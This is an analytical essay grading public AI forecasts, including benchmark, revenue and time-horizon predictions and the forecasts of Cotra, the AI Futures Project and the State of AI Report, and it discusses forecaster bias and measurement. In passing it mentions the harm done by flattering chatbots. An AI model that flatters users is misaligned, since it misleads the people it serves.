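Todd's correction is more generous than it sounds. Six to 18 months is one to three times the stated wait, so it covers progress at anywhere from a third of the predicted pace to the full pace. Progress ran at 70% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts Musk's claim in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Under Todd's rule, this could come true as late as the end of 2027 and still count as only a little optimistic.

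Grading leaders' predictions by their stated dates gives a very different result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had settled by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Musk's claim, Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

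*2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates among the predictions it collected, and warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Any collection of attention-getting claims will have the same bias. Todd relies mainly on a better sample, from a panel that chose its questions before anyone answered them. But his panel data do not cover company leaders, so their place in the ranking rests on the weakest evidence in the comparison.

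The ranking of experts and superforecasters is also fragile. Their medians were almost identical on the time horizon question. Experts were clearly ahead on AI in the 2022 tournament, but perhaps only because they tended to expect faster change in general. If AI had slowed down after March 2025, the public and superforecasters might have ranked above experts with the same forecasts.

Many of the forecasts Todd used were for the end of 2026 or later, so they are censored like LEAP's forecasts for 2030. The share of forecasts that were too low will probably fall as the rest come due.

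### Old starting figures and ignored trends

Outdated baselines explain about half of the AI Digest entrants' miss on Cybench and up to 40% of their miss on revenue, but little elsewhere. For example, the best FrontierMath score was already public when Todd forecast 32%, and he was more bullish than most of the panel.

Failure to extrapolate is a better explanation of the benchmark errors. Todd says that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because steady progress multiplies the score. This can't hold all the way up, since no score can exceed 100%. A common fix is to work with the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

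$$\text{odds} = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 19% in the summer of 2025, which raised the odds of a correct answer more than elevenfold, from 0.020 to 0.235. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 corresponds to odds of 0.47, only double the summer figure after another 16 months. Over the whole of 2025, the score rose from 2% to 40%, which multiplied the odds by about 33. Another year at that rate would have brought the score to 96% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

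Forecasters who extrapolated this way on SWE-bench Verified forecast scores that were too high. The result also depends on which trend a forecaster picks. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two.

A forecast halfway between two equally likely trends is a good median, but a narrow range around it can exclude both outcomes. Suppose the slow trend leads to 25% on some test and the fast one to 90%. If a forecaster predicts 55%, with a range of 40% to 70%, the result will fall outside that range whichever trend holds. Many of the narrow ranges in the records may have come from people who were uncertain about a number but gave little weight to a change in the trend.

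Extrapolation works less well for revenue. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many AI Digest respondents extended a trend, typically assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even extending each company's growth separately would have given too low a figure, because growth sped up.

### Deadlines and the slowness of institutions

An annual list is hard on anyone who is right but early. Suppose a merger or a new law has an even chance of arriving within 18 months, with the same chance each month. The chance that it arrives within 12 months is

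$$1 - 2^{-12/18} \approx 37\%$$

A forecaster who puts an event on a yearly list can be right that it is more likely than not to happen within 18 months, and still miss the one-year deadline nearly two times in three. This fits the *State of AI Report*, where 22 of the 23 misses were events that had not happened by the deadline.

Deadlines do not bias the grading of quantities in the same way, since a number can be above or below the forecast. Over one year, the AI Digest entrants' figure for public concern and their median for SWE-bench Verified were too high, while their revenue figure was too low. Timing may still explain part of the error on public concern, if the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem reaches 2% a year or two late.

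Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, offer another explanation. They argue that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects because a long chain of causes, many of them controlled by people and institutions, separates a better model from a change in society. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. Its predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but those about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he conceded on a podcast.

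The AI Digest survey gives this a little support. The AI Futures Project reports that its own staff beat other entrants by the most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who simply expected more of everything would have done better on Cybench but worse on public concern.

A plain split between capability and adoption does not fit all the evidence. Forecasters underestimated revenue, which depends on customers adopting a product, and they underestimated how many work tasks people would do with AI. They seem to overestimate adoption mainly when it requires many parties to agree or new machinery. A merger needs regulatory approval, a law needs votes, and a robotaxi service needs vehicles and permits. In contrast, a programmer can subscribe to a coding agent in a minute, and a company can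 raise its own risk rating, as OpenAI did for biological threats when forecasters gave that a 30% chance.

This version fits more of the table, but it was devised after the results were known and has at least one clear exception. Shoppers can let an AI agent buy things without anyone else's agreement, yet the *State of AI Report* predicted far more of these purchases than occurred in 2025 and 2026.

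Forecasters can also miss social effects that do occur. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that widely predicted election manipulation by AI did not materialise, while AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. A scorecard cannot show a miss for an effect that nobody listed, so the records may make forecasters seem to expect too much social change, when they have also failed to foresee some of the changes that came.

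### Tests chosen because they are about to move

Organisers pick benchmarks that still have room for improvement and that AI companies care about, and they leave out tests on which progress has stalled and no company is competing. Scores on the chosen benchmarks tend to rise quickly once companies work on them, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A contest built on them will therefore mostly contain questions where the main risk is guessing too low.

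The closest thing to such a test in the records is Steinhardt's benchmark of images altered to fool a classifier. It attracted much less commercial interest than MATH or MMLU, and it was the only one of his four benchmarks on which forecasters overestimated progress. One case can't establish the point, but this one fits the objection.

Companies can also prepare for a test. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to its problems and solutions, except for 50 held-back questions. Forecasters who expected a lower score may have judged the underlying ability correctly but underestimated how well a company would do on this particular set of problems. This objection is much weaker for open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had no solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and forecasters missed by more there than on any benchmark.

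### A yardstick that changes length

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, along with 12 benchmark versions, and checked whether the numbers were consistent enough to support a trend line.

One problem is that testers revise their tests. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measure with version 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. Costa fitted a line through the logarithms of the two sets of results:

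$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

If the new version had multiplied every result by the same factor, $\beta$ would be 1. He found 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a $2^{1.206}$-fold, or about 2.3-fold, increase on the new one, so the same progress looks about a fifth faster on a logarithmic scale.

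Forecasters rely on this measure. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They gave the switch to version 1.1 as one of several reasons. Dividing 5.5 months by Costa's slope gives about 4.6 months. On that estimate, the version change alone could account for almost all of Lifland's revision and more than half of Kokotajlo's.

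The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven systems. Version 1.1 may also be the better measure, in which case the older forecasts relied on one that understated progress. Either way, a forecast made under the old version and a result measured under the new one will differ for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's judgment. Graders need to know to adjust for the change, as the AI Futures Project did before it graded the time horizon in *AI 2027*.

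The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears. Six systems have results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa's slope for them is 0.98 on the log-odds scale, where scores on the two tests rise almost in step, but 1.31 in raw percentage points and 1.98 on a plain logarithmic scale. An analyst could use the same six systems to argue that progress on the new test is about as fast as on the old one or twice as fast. With so few systems, Costa's method would reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems.

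Even a stable metric may not measure what forecasters want to know. Lifland and colleagues, whose model originally depended on METR's time horizon, wrote in August that it is unclear what finite time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers.

### How many separate errors there are

Costa also counted where the measurements come from. Of the 71 quantitative results in his audit, METR supplied 52, or 73%. He converts this into an effective number of sources by adding up the squares of each source's share and taking the reciprocal:

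$$\frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} \approx 1.85$$

The audit draws on 16 sources, but they provide about as much variety as two equally represented sources would. The auditor chose the 62 systems for his own analysis, so this figure describes his sample, not all measurements of AI. It is still a reason to be cautious about counting each new METR result as fresh confirmation of a trend.

Forecast errors overlap in the same way. If $n$ errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

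$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

Independent errors would give $\sigma^2/m$ for a sample of size $m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten forecasts with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasts count as about 3.6.

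The formula for correlated errors weakens the evidence that forecasters underestimate benchmark results. Across the first year of Steinhardt's contest (four benchmark forecasts), the 2022 tournament (three) and the 2025 AI Digest survey (five), forecasters were too low on ten of the 12 and too high on two. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, ten or more would be too low only about 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12 errors count as fewer than two independent ones, and even two independent errors would both be too low a quarter of the time by chance.

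A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and it is probably too high for forecasts from different years. It is more plausible within a single year, when one strong model can raise every score at once and every forecaster must judge whether the faster trend will hold. Counting each contest as one result gives three contests in which scores mostly came out above the forecasts, which would happen one time in eight by luck. There is evidence of a bias, but it is much weaker than it appears from the number of questions. The strongest evidence is the size of the misses on MATH and FrontierMath, not the number of misses.

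Agreement between different kinds of forecast has the same weakness, because the people who make them follow the same releases and benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. But if the errors of three methods have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, together they provide only as much evidence as one and a half independent methods.

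### Too little progress, or too much effect

Some people read the records as proof that the field underestimates AI. Epoch AI makes this argument from the AI Digest survey, whose entrants were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else but still predicted only about half the actual revenue. Lifland and colleagues had published one of the most aggressive forecasts, *AI 2027*, and in November they called the current acceleration "very unexpected". The evidence favors this reading on what AI systems can do and how much customers pay for them.

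The opposite reading is that people expect too much from those abilities once they exist. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. By comparison, Amodei has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in the scenario labeled "extreme".

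So far the graded evidence favors the economists. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This is a weak test because the boldest growth forecasts are mostly about the 2030s, and a forecaster who expects explosive growth in 2032 may also expect very little in 2026.

More argument seems unlikely to close the gap between AI insiders and economists. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. If so, evidence about AI's abilities will change both groups' views without bringing them closer together. For example, an economist can accept that AI has solved a Millennium problem without changing their growth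 forecast.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of a claim from its speed and scale. Williams lists three claims that are often made together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Forecasters have some graded evidence on the first claim, from measures of coding ability and of how much AI speeds up research, but almost none on the third. Moll's bet with MacAskill on US economic growth is one of the few forecasts about the third claim with terms precise enough to grade.

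## Whether any forecaster improved

Most of these forecasters have now graded their own predictions at least once. To show that they have since improved, they would need a higher score on questions at least as hard as the earlier ones. This is hard to establish because the questions and the speed of AI progress change every year.

The text of *AI 2027* has not changed since April 2025, but its authors graded it higher in August 2026 than in February, partly because AI progress had sped up. A forecaster who expects fast progress every year will score better in fast years without having learned anything.

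### Eight lists from the same report

The longest series is the *State of AI Report*'s, with eight graded lists. Here they are in two halves, using the authors' own grades.

| Lists | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 53% | 58% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 39 | 17 | 10 | 12 | 44% | 56% |

With half credit, the early lists score (16 + 1.5)/30 and the late ones (17 + 5)/39, a fall of two points. The standard error of that change depends on how much individual grades (1, ½ or 0) vary within each half:

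$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.218}{30}+\frac{0.182}{39}}\approx 0.11$$

The 95% range therefore runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 20. The strict rate fell by ten points, with a standard error of twelve, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. The test could reliably detect only a very large improvement. For an 80% chance of detection, the authors would have had to go from 58% to nearly 90%.

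The strict rate fell entirely because of the 2025 list, which had two hits and five partials. Without that list, the later lists score 52% strictly and 60% with half credit for partials, almost the same as the early ones. Applying the harshest of the earlier regradings to every list gives 48% for the first half and 41% for the second, a difference that could still be due to chance.

A forecaster's score could also stay flat despite real improvement if the questions got harder. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gets 70% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and 60% of the questions are easy. The overall score is 58%. If the forecaster later gets 75% and 50% right but only a quarter of the questions are easy, the overall score falls to 56%, even though the forecaster improved on both kinds of question.

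There is little evidence on whether this happened. The State of AI Report says its authors prefer calls that are "wrong in an informative way", which is a reason to pick hard questions, but that reason would have applied in 2018 too. Benaich has also been the sole author since 2023, so the two halves don't come from the same forecasters.

To tell whether any forecaster improved, we would need a record of how likely each event looked beforehand. Readers can now vote on the nine open forecasts for 2027 in the State of AI Report's scorecard. These voters are self-selected and can't replace a forecasting panel, but their votes would at least show roughly how difficult each list of forecasts was.

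### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025

The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who writes *Planned Obsolescence* and now works at METR, are a better test of learning because she publishes numerical predictions, grades them and explains what she changed.

Ajeya Cotra's best-known early forecast, the 2020 "biological anchors" report, used the computing power needed to train transformative AI to estimate when it would arrive. In a retrospective of the report, quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading of its scenario, Scott Alexander found her close on company spending and the price of computing, but far off on algorithmic progress, which had run at 200% a year.

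In December 2024 she entered the AI Digest contest. Planned Obsolescence reports that her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she answered about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She noted that people are usually said to make the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating usefulness.

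Epoch AI notes that she still finished third of 421 entrants, but a high rank is a poor baseline for measuring improvement. If luck and skill each accounted for half of the variation in scores, someone who came third would expect to finish around 50th the next time against the same field, even with no loss of skill.

### What she changed for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra forecast $110 billion in annualized revenue for the same three companies. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for growth in 2025. But fivefold growth from $30.5 billion would be about $152 billion. Her forecast was 3.6 times the starting value, and her $17 billion forecast for 2025 was also 3.6 times the starting value in the survey. She had diagnosed the error correctly, but she forecast the same growth rate as she had the year before.

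That median will very probably be too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. But the result will probably fall between her 20th percentile of $60 billion and her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon failed sooner. The longest horizon at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes, and it had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, it would reach just under 20 hours by December 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

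Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder. If the horizon went back to doubling every six months, it would reach about 38 hours by December, close to her 80th-percentile forecast. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which requires a doubling about every three and a half months.

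The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test has few tasks that long. Of its 19 tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon through the end of the year, so her 100-hour forecast may never be properly graded.

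In her January forecast, she took the established trend and added a margin, but the trend then changed. The forecast was not careless, and she had not overcorrected for her benchmark predictions being too high the year before.

### Ten tasks, graded in August

In January Cotra also listed ten things, in five areas, that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance and each of the five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status on August 13.

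| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Possible by December |
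| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

AI progress in mathematics exceeded Cotra's expectations the most. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. She had expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by December, but the best was 94% by September. On the journal paper, people objected that AI agents could find proofs but could not explain them well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra decided that she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

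Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that rate, a milestone she expected at the end of December would arrive between late August and early October. Her estimate is an impression from ten tasks, and she warned that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People whose views she respects had told her when she made her forecasts that they were probably somewhat too bullish.

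Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Their assessments of the birthday party differed, with Fable's being that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Fable initially counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Anyone using AI models as graders should ask for the evidence behind each grade, as she did.

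Her final Brier score may not show that progress was faster than she expected. If four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones are done by December, her probabilities will have been exactly right, and she will score 0.16. If all five easier tasks and two harder ones are done, she will also score 0.16, although seven advances will have happened where she expected five. Her directional bias would be zero in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

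### The ten percent chance

Cotra's boldest January forecast was a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this seemed high. In March she wrote that 10% felt about right again, and in August she declined to raise it just because easier milestones had come early.

Then METR reported in November that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies about the researchers themselves. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labor is in turn only one input to better software, since researchers also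 need computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, then

$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power}}$$

and making software progress two to three times as fast by speeding up labor alone takes four to nine times the labor. She then allowed for the easiest ideas running out sooner at the higher pace, and arrived at about tenfold, though she called this very uncertain.

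A tenfold speed-up still leaves people in the process, so the event she gave a 10% chance will probably not happen by December 31. If it doesn't, her forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, which is almost perfect but is almost no evidence of whether 10% was the right probability.

### Better methods, then a surprise

The AI Futures Project had made the most serious effort to improve its methods before that report came out. In April its researchers still regarded the time horizon as their best single piece of evidence on automated coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added two other ways to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, based on revenue and on coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over unaided work, $U-1$, doubles every $T$ months:

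$$\text{months until automation} = T\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast ($U=2$), that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20 ($U^*=20$) and that the gain doubled every five months. These estimates put full automation 21 months away, in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the researchers found "somewhat encouraging" as a sign that their forecasts were robust.

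With the same numbers, the formula predicts an uplift of about 2.5 in November, while Cotra's estimate for that month was about 10. Her estimate covers all research labor, and the uplift for coding alone, which the formula predicts, should be even larger. The agreement between the three methods did not prevent this error, because the same people had chosen the inputs to all of them and had worked from much the same evidence.

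A survey of Anthropic's staff would have given a better forecast. In April, staff estimated their coding uplift at 4, and the trend in their answers, after one adjustment, implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Extending that trend to November gives 13, and staff now informally report about 12. Kokotajlo had discounted the survey because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. That was sensible, and it is easy to pick the best method in hindsight. The later staff reports may be inflated in the same way, so Cotra's similar figure, derived from METR's estimate, is a better check.

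Lifland and colleagues looked for the causes of their error in November but reached no strong conclusions. They have changed their dates a great deal, but they can't yet say which part of the model to fix.

### Did the panels and contests learn?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists modestly raised how important they expected AI to be in 2040 after AI surpassed several of their forecasts. Nobody can grade that revision for years, so the time horizon question is a more useful test of whether they learned.

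The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected the 80% horizon to double in about seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025. Cotra had abandoned that pace in early March as too slow, and AI had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. Most panelists had apparently raised their general expectations for AI without changing how fast they thought the 80% horizon would grow.

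The AI Digest contest allows a cleaner comparison because it asked about the revenue of the same three companies two years in a row. Their revenue would reach $103 billion in 2026 if it grew 3.4-fold, as the first group assumed for 2025, and $146 billion if it repeated 2025's actual growth of about 4.8-fold. Entrants who read AI Futures Project's launch post knew that the previous group had underestimated revenue. The 2026 questions resolve on December 31, and the median forecast should then be compared with both figures, because a group that had learned nothing might still come close to the actual revenue if growth slowed.

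Todd is the only one of these forecasters who says plainly that he improved. He says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped misreading percentage scores and splitting the difference between trends, and that he was more accurate afterwards.

The best evidence that he improved is his time horizon forecast, which was nearly twice the panel's median and looked on track in October. His revenue forecast may turn out too high, whereas his earlier errors were too low. But both forecasts are still open, and he was already more bullish than most of the panel when he made those errors. If progress speeds up, the more bullish forecasters will score better than the rest even if their judgment hasn't improved.

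### What training and feedback can do

Forecasters improve with training. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module lasting under an hour. In each of four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's. Practice also helped. Good Judgment, a company that sells team forecasts, reports in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently outperformed individuals in the project's randomized trials.

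The project could measure such small gains because many trained and untrained people answered the same questions at the same time, so question difficulty and the pace of events affected both groups equally. A single author comparing this year with last year has no such control. A calibrated forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Detecting a 10% improvement in that score four times out of five would take about 1,200 questions before the change and another 1,200 after it, or 240 years of forecasting at ten questions a year.

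Annual lists are also a slow way to practise. The *State of AI Report* has had eight rounds of feedback in eight years, and each round showed which events happened but not whether the report's confidence was justified, because it hadn't stated any. A forecaster on a monthly panel can get far more feedback if enough of the questions resolve within weeks or months rather than in 2030. The training gains also come from geopolitics, where a forecaster can often ask how frequently similar events have happened. That habit misled Caplan when he bet on how AI would do in his exams.

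### Changes that readers can check

Several forecasters have changed what they publish, which is easier to verify than whether their skill changed. Cotra's 2026 list gives percentiles for four quantities and explicit probabilities for everything else except her index forecast, so readers can test her calibration as well as count her correct predictions.

Cotra also changed a definition. Her January milestone was the point at which a company could fire all its staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace, a threshold she called arbitrary. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she warned that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She used "adequacy" for the first point at which machines can make any progress without people. By August she was using "parity" for the point at which a company would do better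 to fire its human researchers than to give up its AI agents. The clearer terms should make her later forecasts easier to grade but harder to compare with the January one, though she thinks parity and the original milestone would occur at similar times.

The AI Futures Project now gives each author's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In August, Kokotajlo's range for automated coding ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The ranges show that Lifland considered 2027 possible even when his median was 2030. The group also puts its model online, so readers can change the assumptions and see how the dates change.

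The *State of AI Report* now lets anyone download its full dataset of grades, which makes regrading easier for outsiders, but its author still has not assigned probabilities to its nine forecasts for 2027.
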